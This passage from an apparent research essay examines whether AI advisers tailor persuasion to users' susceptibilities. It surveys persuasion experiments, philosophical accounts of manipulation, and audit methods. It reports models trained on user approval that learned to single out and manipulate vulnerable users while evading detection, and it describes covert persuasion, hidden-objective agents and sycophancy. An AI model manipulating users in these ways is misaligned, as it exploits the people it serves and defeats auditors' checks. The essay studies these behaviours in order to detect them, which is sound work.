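Salvi and colleagues originally called this difference statistically significant, but their *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the data, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent (P = 0.07), and they now say this comparison can't establish that personalisation adds anything.

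The interval is so wide that the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from tailoring and with none. Suppose 40 per cent of people would end up agreeing with a GPT-4 that knew nothing about them. On the central estimate, giving it their data would raise that to about 50 per cent, but the interval runs from 39 to 60.

In a smaller finding relevant to Ana and Ben, the researchers found no meaningful difference in writing style between the personalised and ordinary GPT-4 debates. They suspect that the personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised. If so, an auditor who compared only the tone of two replies would have missed the tailoring.

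### Messages matched to personality

Age and party are quite different traits from deference. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies of messages tailored to personality or values, with 1,788 participants in total. For the first two, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants marked which advertisement worked better on a scale with one advertisement at each end, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

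Among the first 120 people, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extraverted advertisement. In a repeat with 471 people, this fell to 0.29. The effect of openness fell from 0.36 to 0.16 and that of conscientiousness from 0.29 to 0.20, while agreeableness had no detectable effect either time. In the repeat, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities. Telling them didn't detectably weaken the effect, so a warning label might not protect Ana much.

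*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a similar pattern with real political advertisements from Facebook. In samples of 440 and 804 people, how closely an advertisement's appeal to open-minded people matched a participant's own openness predicted how persuasive the participant rated it.

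People can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds. The iPhone studies also compared each advertisement with one written for the opposite personality, which is a weak baseline. However, Matz and colleagues report that personalised messages were more effective overall than non-personalised ones across their sub-studies. These also covered climate appeals and used other measures of effectiveness, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the iPhone ratings alone.

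### Larger political experiments

Experiments that measure political opinions before and after a message have found much less benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people and tailor some of the messages to the reader's demographic and political details. They instructed GPT-4 to hide that it was an AI and that it was targeting the reader. Targeted messages raised support for a position by 4.83 percentage points and untargeted ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.23). In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that either targeting or back-and-forth conversation did much better than a single generic message.

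The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three ways of fitting the conversation to the person:

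- They gave the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons the person had written for it.
- They trained models on successful conversations, half of which included this information and nine further facts, such as age, ideology and trust in AI.
- They trained a second model to predict which of several candidate replies would persuade this particular person, and sent that one.

Together, these methods added 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the audience's core moral values, which is a kind of tailoring, was less persuasive than the simple instruction.

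### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Topic | What the AI knew | Format | Compared with | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | US social and political issues | Six demographic and political facts | Debate, one or two sentences per stage | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds +48.7% (−2.9 to +127.6) |
| Matz and colleagues, first two studies | iPhones | One personality trait per advertisement | Single advertisement | Advertisement for the opposite trait | 0.16 to 0.40 standard deviations for three traits, none for a fourth |
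| Hackenburg and Margetts | Political issues | Demographic and political details | Single message | Untargeted message | −1.4 points, within chance |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | UK political issues | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | About seven turns | Same method without the data | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |

Studies probably disagree largely because they compare tailored messages with different alternatives. Tailoring seems to help most reliably when the alternative is a message written for somebody else. But without tailoring, Ana's adviser would give her its best answer for people in general, and the political experiments suggest that such an answer persuades almost as well.

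The comparison in the conversation experiments has a different problem. A model without personal data still reads everything the person types and, as the earlier sections showed, can infer a good deal from it. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of giving the model a file about the person, not the effect of the model adapting to the person during the conversation. The second effect is the relevant one for Ana, whose adviser has only her messages. None of these experiments measured it, which would require stopping the model from using its inferences, perhaps by steering, and then seeing how many minds it changed.

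Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points. These differences roughly indicate how much responding to the individual could add, though a conversation also has room for many more facts.

The kind of personal data may matter too. Salvi and colleagues expect tailoring to psychological traits to have a stronger effect than tailoring to the basic demographics they used. That is plausible, but a person's own reasons for their opinion should be among the most useful things a persuader could have, and supplying those reasons still helped very little. Nobody in these experiments told the model how anxious or deferential someone was. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that argues against people's views while adapting to their heart rate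 and pupil size, at first without telling them. The study had 24 participants, so it could detect only a very large effect.

The topic may also matter. Choosing a phone is partly a matter of taste, so it makes sense that different people like different advertisements. In the debates, a personalised GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human opponents on issues where people held weak or moderate opinions, but the advantage was not statistically significant where they held strong ones. Many people have never formed a firm view about how much future generations count. If that makes them easier to persuade, it may also leave more room for tailoring, but the estimates for the separate topic groups are too imprecise to show this.

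### How much comes from sheer volume

More recent models are considerably more persuasive than the ones in the early experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Relative to a neutral chat, random members of the public moved people's opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and the AI by about 13.

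The researchers had the AI use the same strategy for everybody, providing information, and didn't vary what it knew about the person, so their results don't directly measure the effect of tailoring. They do suggest that most of the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

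The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could detect no remaining difference between humans and AI. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening did no better than those who said they had relied on facts.

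This leaves little for tailoring to explain, but making many claims could have the same effect as tailoring. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a larger number of claims may make it more likely that people meet the argument they are most receptive to. Suppose there are 40 arguments for a position and only one would persuade Ana. A persuader who knows nothing about her and makes 12 of them at random has a 30 per cent chance of including it, while one who makes 37 has a 92.5 per cent chance. Knowing which argument works on Ana would raise the first persuader's chance by 70 percentage points and the second's by only 7.5.

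If that is right, tailoring should matter most when a persuader can say little. The debate experiment, in which GPT-4 had one or two sentences per stage, fits this idea. The single messages that Hackenburg and Margetts tested fit it less well, since targeting didn't help there either. This matters for Ana because most people don't want 37 claims in reply to a question. An adviser that keeps its answer short has to choose among the arguments, and her deference could affect which ones it chooses.

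Other experiments also suggest that facts matter, though not always how many there are. *Just the Facts* (2026) covers dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. An AI told to give relevant facts and counterarguments, but not to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI told to persuade. Only an AI told not to use evidence or reasoned argument did clearly worse. Asking for short replies roughly halved their length and removed a third of the claims, with no detected loss of effect. But in a voting experiment reported in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, chatbots lost more than half of their effect when they couldn't use facts.

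Changing what people do may depend on more than giving them information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Claude again had the same instructions for everyone, which included explaining what a donation achieves. But people rated Claude and the fundraisers most differently on helping them plan a donation and on building up their commitment step by step.

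All these results concern policies, candidates, conspiracy theories or a charity, topics on which there are plenty of facts to supply. Fewer facts bear on how much future people matter, so an adviser discussing that question might depend more on framing and choice of examples. The evidence so far doesn't show how much tailoring would add in that case.

### When the persuasion is hidden

In most of these experiments, people knew that they were in a debate or reading a message meant to persuade, whereas Ana thinks she is getting advice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a situation closer to hers in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had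 an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The hidden chatbot did adapt to its users in one respect, by taking the opposite side from each person. But the experiment compares hidden with open persuasion, so it can't show whether fitting the arguments to people's psychology would have helped either kind.

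The result is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into conversations on other subjects, but less so about advice. Ana raises the moral question herself and stays on it, as people do in an open debate, but she isn't on her guard because she doesn't know that the adviser is trying to persuade her. Neither condition in the experiment included people who were focused on the question but unaware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

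Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents for help with financial and emotional decisions. One agent was neutral, a second had a hidden objective, and a third had the same kind of objective and a set of established psychological tactics to choose from. In the version first posted in February 2025, about 60 per cent of people in the financial task shifted towards a harmful option after talking to either manipulative agent, compared with about 36 per cent after talking to the neutral one. The agent with the tactics was no more effective than the one without them, which suggests that the hidden objective caused the harm and the tactics added little, though the study was small.

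### What an average can hide

A perfect detector of tailoring would miss most of the influence these experiments measured. Based on the figures from the 2025 experiments, removing all the benefit of personal data would reduce a 9.4-point effect to about 9. Suppose the adviser gives Ana and Ben the same 37 claims in favour of future people and no objections. A user-swap test finds no difference between the replies. A probe finds that the adviser represents Ana as deferential, and steering confirms that this doesn't affect the reply she gets. Both may still change their minds. The AI's lead over human persuaders held in nearly all the groups Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues examined, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

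It would still be a mistake to ignore tailoring because its average benefit is small. An average gain is the share of people affected multiplied by how far it moves them:

0.43 points = 2% of people × 21.5 points

The average gain would therefore be the same 0.43 points whether tailoring moved everyone by that amount or moved one person in fifty by more than 20 points and the rest not at all. The two cases are hard to distinguish by the spread of opinions after the conversation. If the standard deviation is otherwise 20 points, such a large shift in one person in fifty raises it only to about 20.2. Comparing subgroups helps only if the researchers happened to measure whatever makes those people susceptible. There is no direct evidence that the gain in the 2025 experiments was this uneven, but the study of Claude Code users' identities found that kind of pattern in a model's behaviour.

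A model can also learn to single out susceptible people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate users to get it. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies during training, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

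The experiment shows that ordinary training on user approval can produce tailoring aimed at very few people, which a user-swap test can easily miss. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, an auditor who tries the adviser on 50 randomly chosen users has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no susceptible users. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real people an adviser could manipulate like this.

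## When does an adviser adapt to the person rather than to the question?

Even if an auditor can show that the adviser changed its arguments for Ana, it may have done nothing wrong, because good advisers adapt to people all the time. The auditor also needs to know what the adviser adapted to. There are four main possibilities:

| What the adviser adapts to | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that bear on the answer | She supports a sick parent, so it suggests giving less to long-term causes | He sets a city's flood budget, so it discusses damage in 2100 |
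| Existing knowledge | She has never met discounting, so it explains the idea first | He uses discount rates at work, so it skips the explanation |
| Values | She puts family first, so it talks about her descendants | He wants to prevent as much suffering as possible, so it counts lives |
| Susceptibilities | She finds it hard to disagree with authority, so it cites respected philosophers | He is proud of his rigour, so it dares him to defend a number |

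Ana and Ben asked how much weight the interests of future people should carry. Facts about the two of them matter much less to that question than they would if they had asked what they should do. If future people count for nearly as much as people alive now, that is true whoever is asking. A large difference in the substance of the two replies therefore needs some explanation other than that the right answer is different for Ana and Ben.

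An adviser who adapts to what people know should change the order and length of an explanation, but everyone should end up with the same considerations. If Ana, a beginner, gets a patient explanation of discounting but never hears the main objection to the adviser's view, her lack of background can't explain the omission.

Adapting to a susceptibility isn't always bad. An adviser that notices Ana's deference could tell her that philosophers disagree and ask what she thinks before offering a view. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, make a similar distinction for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. They ask whether a nudge is hidden, and whether it exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making or is meant to correct it. A probe reading of "deferential" would be the same whether the adviser exploited Ana's deference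 or tried to counter it.

### Why values are the hard case

On most practical questions, an adviser can take a person's values as given. If Ben likes mountains, a travel adviser should suggest mountains without asking whether he is right to like them. But Ana's feeling that she owes more to her family than to strangers in the year 2300 is already part of an answer to her question. An adviser that simply accepts this feeling gives Ana her own opinion back as advice, while ignoring it would mean disregarding a moral judgment that might be correct.

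The adviser could instead argue from Ana's values, by pointing out that her great-great-grandchildren will be among those future people. This is a normal way to reason about ethics, and often the only way to change someone's mind without appealing to authority. But people hold many values, and an adviser can choose only those that support its conclusion. Suppose Ana also thinks that people should look after their neighbours before anyone else. An adviser that brings up her descendants and never mentions her neighbours is using her values selectively to steer her. An auditor can check whether the reply covers the values that count against its conclusion.

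The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a stricter standard for democratic persuasion, proposed by the political theorist Keith Dowding, under which persuaders should not appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. An adviser that gives no weight to family ties would then have to leave Ana's descendants out of its argument. That seems too strict if the adviser is open about what it is doing, for example by saying, "I don't think family ties settle this, but if you do, here is what follows."

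Values can also change over many conversations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system that learns someone's preferences gradually shifts them towards its own ends. If a year of chats with an adviser has weakened Ana's sense of obligation to her family, an adviser that defers to her values is partly deferring to its own earlier influence.

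Even asking for someone's opinion can serve two purposes. A tutor asks Ana what she thinks so far to help her think further. But *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, points out that people's starting positions also show whose opinions have the most room to change, which is useful to a persuader.

### Is the influence hidden?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, but acknowledges that the two are hard to separate. Philosophers have proposed several ways to separate them, which lead to different conclusions about Ana and Ben.

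Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. The vulnerabilities include biases that most people share and an individual's particular fears and hopes. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist advertises to people suspected of having depression, only at the times of day when they probably feel worst. This tactic would be manipulative even if the advertisements were entirely accurate.

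Ana's case fits this definition well. The adviser appeals to respected philosophers because she is deferential, and she couldn't discover that reason by rereading the reply. Ben's case is less clear. He can see that the adviser is challenging him and can check the arithmetic, but he can't see that the adviser chose the challenge because of his pride. He also can't see that the adviser left out the difficulty of predicting the distant future, which might have been his best objection. Whether the influence on him is hidden depends on whether he only has to know what the argument is or also why he was given it.

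*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly than Susser and colleagues do, as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. An adviser that announced "I think future people matter almost as much as we do" and then exploited Ana's deference would be manipulating her under Susser and colleagues' definition, but not under this one.

The main objection to both definitions is that some manipulation is obvious. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She knows what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether the father manipulates Janice depends on what she notices.

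Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. *Annie, Are You Okay?* makes this less convincing, because its participants clearly noticed when the AI was using their personal context, but their rankings still moved towards the AI's. They may have had good reasons to move, since a personalised argument can still be right. For Ana, a notice saying "this reply was personalised" might satisfy the definition without protecting her much.

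Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people by reducing their autonomy, meaning their ability to decide for reasons they recognise and endorse as their own. They think it does some harm even when it helps someone reach their own goals, because it interferes with how the person decides. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether autonomy was lost. On this view, an auditor who found that the adviser had exploited Ana's deference would not have shown that her decision was any less her own.

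### Does the adviser lead her away from its own ideals?

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers that a manipulator can operate. He holds that beliefs should be true, people should attend to what is relevant, desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. On his account, an influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move someone away from these ideals, as the influencer understands them, whether or not the influence is hidden.

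This account explains how a completely true reply can be manipulative. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried about losing her job, and Jack reminds her of it so that she will be too anxious to resist his choice. What he says about her job may be accurate, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. Noggle does not consider it manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper importance, even though this appeals to emotion.

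The adviser's omission matters most in Ana's case. The adviser is manipulating her if it considers special obligations to people close to us a serious objection but leaves them out because she won't ask. If it sincerely considers them irrelevant, it isn't manipulating her, though it may be wrong or arrogant. The same applies to the objection it withheld from Ben.

An auditor could try to find out what the adviser considers relevant by asking it, in a fresh conversation, to list and rate the considerations on both sides. If it rates special obligations as one of the strongest objections but never mentions them to Ana, the omission counts against it. This check is imperfect because the adviser may assume a default user even when none is described, and its list may not reflect what determines its replies.

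Applying Noggle's account to a language model raises a deeper problem, because the account could excuse an adviser whose standards change with each listener. It was designed to excuse sincere people, who usually have fairly stable views about what matters to a question. A model's apparent view might change with the user, so that it rates expert opinion highly in Ana's conversation and arithmetic highly in Ben's. Each reply would then be sincere by the standard that applied in that conversation.

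Noggle thought that outsiders could seldom identify manipulation. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, they would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones already was, how angry Smith thought Jones should be, and what effect Smith expected to have. Probes and decoders could help show how a model represents the user's current feelings, but they reveal much less about how it represents what the user ought to feel.

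### Would it have used a bad argument if that had worked better?

Klenk looks for something missing in the influencer. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there are for it.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win votes. The voters learn something true, but the politician would have used anything else that worked. Klenk considers this manipulative, a position he calls the indifference view.

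The account therefore raises doubts about the adviser's reply to Ben that the other accounts might not. The arithmetic about discounting is correct and gives Ben a reason to reconsider. But if the adviser chose it only because numbers persuade people like Ben, and would have flattered him if flattery worked better, the soundness of the argument isn't enough to clear the adviser.

The indifference view also suits AI because it doesn't require a conscious intention. Klenk looks at the function that explains a system's behaviour. A video recommender that keeps people watching has that function even if nobody at the company meant to exploit them. Similarly, if training on user approval has taught an adviser to reassure anxious people, the adviser reassures them because doing so earned approval, and it reveals reasons to them only by accident.

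The drawback of this account is that any system trained on approval might count as manipulative, even one that gives excellent advice. Klenk acknowledges this risk for generative AI. He also doesn't think manipulation in this sense is always wrong, since parents often influence small children without explaining their reasons. To apply the account, he suggests comparing the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen if it had been trying to reveal reasons. An auditor could ask for the reply that would best help Ana understand both sides and compare it with the one she got.

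### Four features to look for in an AI system

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises the earlier definitions of manipulation around four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It applies these features to systems that may learn to manipulate without their designers wanting them to.

A system had an *incentive* to influence people in some way if doing so would have increased its reward in training. If users like Ana approve of reassuring answers, the adviser had an incentive to reassure them, but that doesn't show that it learned to do so.

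A system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that they aren't attributing a mind to it. A possible sign of intent is that the system changes its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence on a person. For example, if Ana stopped trusting experts, the adviser might switch to stories about children to support the same conclusion. The researchers also warn that a system's planning might influence someone's mental state without looking like planning to do so, so an auditor who searches the activations for something like "exploit her deference" might find nothing.

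*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They count influence as persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent. This conflicts with Klenk's view of Janice and her father, so an auditor has to choose between the two views when the user knows about the influence.

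*Harm* is the hardest feature to apply to moral advice. Under one definition, an action harms Ana if she would have been better off without it. With financial advice, an auditor could at least compare how much money she has with how much she would have had. With moral advice, the auditor would have to compare what she believes about future generations with what she would have believed without the adviser, and judging which belief leaves her better off requires taking a position on the question she asked.

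The disagreements between these accounts may never be resolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Shlomo Cohen's argument that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only features that a case can have to varying degrees. It also quotes Barnhill's advice to identify the specific feature that prompts the accusation and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. That is probably the best approach for an auditor, because people can check and debate a finding such as "the adviser left out the strongest objection when advising deferential users" even if they disagree about whether to call it manipulation.

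### What good teachers do

An obvious defence of the adviser is that good teachers also fit their arguments to their audience. A physics teacher might explain momentum with ice skaters to one pupil and with equations to another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. Such a system is useful only if it changes what students believe. People can also consent to such influence, for example by asking a recommender to help them learn more maths.

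The defence is strong when it covers explanation. If Ana understands an idea better through a story and Ben through a sum, giving each the version that suits them helps both see the same reason. The defence is weaker when the adviser chooses what will make Ana *agree*. In maths, helping pupils understand and getting them to agree mostly coincide, because the teacher is leading them to answers that others can check, but nobody can check the adviser's view of future generations in that way.

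A philosophy tutor is therefore a better comparison than a maths teacher. A good tutor also uses knowledge of a student's temperament, but often to make agreement harder. The tutor asks Ana, who accepts conclusions because famous people hold them, to criticise those people's views, and asks Ben, who enjoys demolishing arguments, to build one. An adviser that knew Ana and Ben this well but used the knowledge only to ease them towards one conclusion would hardly be teaching them.

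### Would a fully informed user endorse it?

An accurate representation of its user helps a language model earn approval by being useful, but it also helps the model earn approval it doesn't deserve. To separate these effects, Choi and colleagues at Transluce suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse the personalisation.

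The rule works well on easy cases. Ana would probably be happy to learn that the adviser explained discounting because she seemed not to know about it, but she would probably object if she learned that it cited famous philosophers because she finds it hard to disagree with them. The rule also fits the idea of autonomy that Susser and colleagues use, which doesn't require people to reflect on every influence, as long as they could reflect on it and endorse it.

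The meaning of "fully informed" is less clear on a moral question. If it included knowing the right answer, nobody could apply the rule. Under a more workable version, Ana would be fully informed if she knew what the adviser inferred about her, how this changed the reply, and what she would have read otherwise. She could then judge the method without first settling how much future people matter.

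Even that version has a weakness in Ana's case, because the deference that made her easy to influence also makes her approval less informative. If the adviser explains that it kept things simple for her benefit, she may well agree that this was kind. Carroll and colleagues note a related problem in research, where merely asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour can lead them to say yes.

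It would be better to ask Ana beforehand what kinds of adaptation she wants than to ask her afterwards whether she approves of a change. She might want simple language and no pressure, but also the best argument against whatever the adviser recommends. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people afterwards, but someone whom the adviser has persuaded to care about the distant future will probably be glad of it, whatever method the adviser used.

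*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of personalised robots, proposes conditions that depend less on approval. Influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. Ana's goal was to work out what to think. A reply doesn't serve that goal if it changes her mind but leaves her unable to state the other side. An auditor could test this by asking her to explain the best objection to her new view.

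### Measuring the difference between two users

All these accounts need evidence that the arguments really depend on the person, which a user-swap test can supply. To put a number on the result, an auditor collects many replies for each user, sorts the arguments into types, and works out how common each type is:

P(argument | question, user)

The *total variation distance* then measures how far apart the two sets of shares are:

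distance = ½ × Σ | P(argument | question, Ana) − P(argument | question, Ben) |

The sum is over all types of argument. The result is 0 if Ana and Ben get the same mix and 1 if they never get the same type of argument.

Suppose the adviser sometimes makes users feel guilty about what they are leaving to their descendants, and otherwise presents evidence:

| Argument | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
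| Appeal to guilt | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Evidence | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

distance = ½ × (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.5

Half of Ana's arguments would have to change type for her mix to match Ben's. Someone shown one of the arguments could guess which of the two received it and be right 75 per cent of the time, by guessing Ana for an appeal to guilt and Ben for evidence. If the mixes were the same, they would be right half the time.

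Making someone feel guilty isn't always manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may be fine if what the person prefers to do is seriously immoral. But whether guilt is appropriate depends on what people have done or plan to do, not on how easily they feel guilty. If Ana and Ben live in much the same way, an adviser that thinks guilt is warranted has as much reason to use it on Ben as on Ana.

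### What has to stay the same

A distance of 0.5 means little until the auditor has ruled out innocent explanations, such as Ana having asked to hear what the experts think. The auditor should give both users the same final question, word for word, and put the signs of temperament in earlier messages or in a memory file.

Those earlier messages also have to match in everything else that could justify a different answer, including what the users know and which values they have stated. If the anxious version of the user has three children and the confident version has none, a difference in the answers could reflect that fact rather than the user's susceptibility. The model version, hidden instructions and settings should also be identical, as should the permitted length, because a longer reply has room for more kinds of argument.

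Chance produces some distance between two users even when the adviser treats them the same way. If appeals to guilt make up 35 per cent of the arguments for everyone and the auditor samples 20 independent arguments per user, the measured distance will be about 0.12 on average. With 500 per user, it falls to about 0.02. The simplest safeguard is to measure the distance between Ana and a second copy of Ana.

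The auditor's categories matter more than one might expect. Suppose all of Ana's evidence consists of case studies and all of Ben's consists of statistics. Splitting "evidence" into those two types gives

distance = ½ × (|0.60 − 0.10| + |0.40 − 0| + |0 − 0.90|) = 0.9

The distance has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the replies haven't changed. Finer categories can raise the distance but never lower it. The auditor should therefore choose the categories before seeing the replies, and whoever sorts the arguments shouldn't know which user received them. The categories should also record which objections each reply includes, since leaving one out may matter more than anything the adviser adds.

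Even a carefully controlled distance measures only how much the arguments differ. The distance would be the same whether the adviser appealed more to Ana's guilt because such appeals easily move her or because training had mistakenly taught it that anxious people like hearing about their descendants. Comparing the results with those for questions on which the adviser has nothing to gain can help separate targeting from general habits of style.

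### Same conclusion, different arguments

An adviser deserves particular suspicion when it gives people different arguments for the same conclusion. Suppose it recommends giving future people nearly full weight in 95 per cent of its replies to each of Ana and Ben. The distance between its conclusions is then zero, while the distance between its arguments is 0.5. If the arguments had led to the conclusion, one might expect such different arguments to lead to different conclusions at least sometimes. This pattern would appear if the adviser started with the conclusion and then chose whatever arguments would get each person to accept it.

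However, honest advisers also give different people different arguments for the same conclusion. A doctor may talk to one smoker about lung function and to another about seeing a grandchild grow up, and tell both of them to stop. There are several good reasons to stop smoking, and each patient hears the one that means most to them. If several independent arguments support a conclusion, it should stay the same when the adviser switches between them. The doctor's approach is easier to accept because the evidence about smoking is so strong, and there is no comparable evidence about how much weight future people deserve.

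A model can also show this pattern without choosing arguments for their effect. It may have learned a fairly fixed opinion in training, along with a habit of matching the tone of the conversation. Ana would then get gentle arguments and Ben combative ones for the same conclusion, even if the other kind would have persuaded each of them just as well. If advisers that choose arguments for effect show the pattern twice as often as advisers that don't, an auditor who put the chance of such selection at 30 per cent would raise it to only about 46 per cent after finding the pattern.

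An adviser whose conclusion changes with the user may also be adapting to the person rather than to the question. For example, it could tell Ana that future people matter enormously and Ben that they hardly matter because that is what each wants to hear, which is sycophancy and arguably worse advice.

The auditor can learn more from a fixed conclusion by testing how the adviser responds to an objection. In a copy of Ana's conversation, the auditor adds a reply from her saying that some respected philosophers think we owe more to people close to us. If the adviser addresses that objection or becomes less certain, its conclusion depends at least partly on reasons. If it stops talking about philosophers and tells her how guilty she would feel if she let her descendants down, it is behaving much more like a system trying to keep its influence over her. A sincere advocate might also change arguments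 at that point, so the auditor still has to read the new argument and decide whether it answers Ana's objection.

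## Can inspecting the user model expose tailored arguments?

If a user-swap test finds that Ana and Ben get different arguments, the auditor still doesn't know which of the adviser's inferences about them made the difference. Reading and editing the user model could help, and the methods from the earlier sections fit together into a procedure:

1. Read the attributes that might affect how the adviser persuades someone, such as Ana's deference.
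2. Edit one of them in the activations, say from "deferential" to "confident", and leave her question as she wrote it.
3. Compare the arguments in the edited and unedited replies.
4. Judge whether the adviser had a legitimate reason to argue differently with a more confident Ana.

No published study appears to have run the full procedure on an adviser's arguments. Researchers have tested its parts separately, mostly on other tasks, and their results show where the full procedure is likely to fail.

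### Choosing what to read

The most studied probes read age, gender and social status, which may not be the attributes that matter here. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports, on a four-point scale, how closely two models' replies reflected users' perspectives. Replies scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model had a very accurate picture of a user's political views than when it had none. Users' demographics made no significant difference. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing the preference in a user's profile moved 94.8 per cent of responses to the opposite side. An auditor should therefore read the model's estimates of Ana's opinions and of what she wants from the conversation before its estimate of her age.

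Cheng and colleagues come closest to this with their probes for what a user wants. On the larger Llama model, the probes for wanting emotional support accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with an average of 64 per cent across all nine assumptions. Wanting support is easy to recognise from the wording of a message, so a classifier without access to the activations might do nearly as well. The finding more relevant to Ana and Ben is that models that assumed the user was right were also more likely to leave a doubtful premise unchallenged (a correlation of 0.47).

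### Editing one attribute at a time

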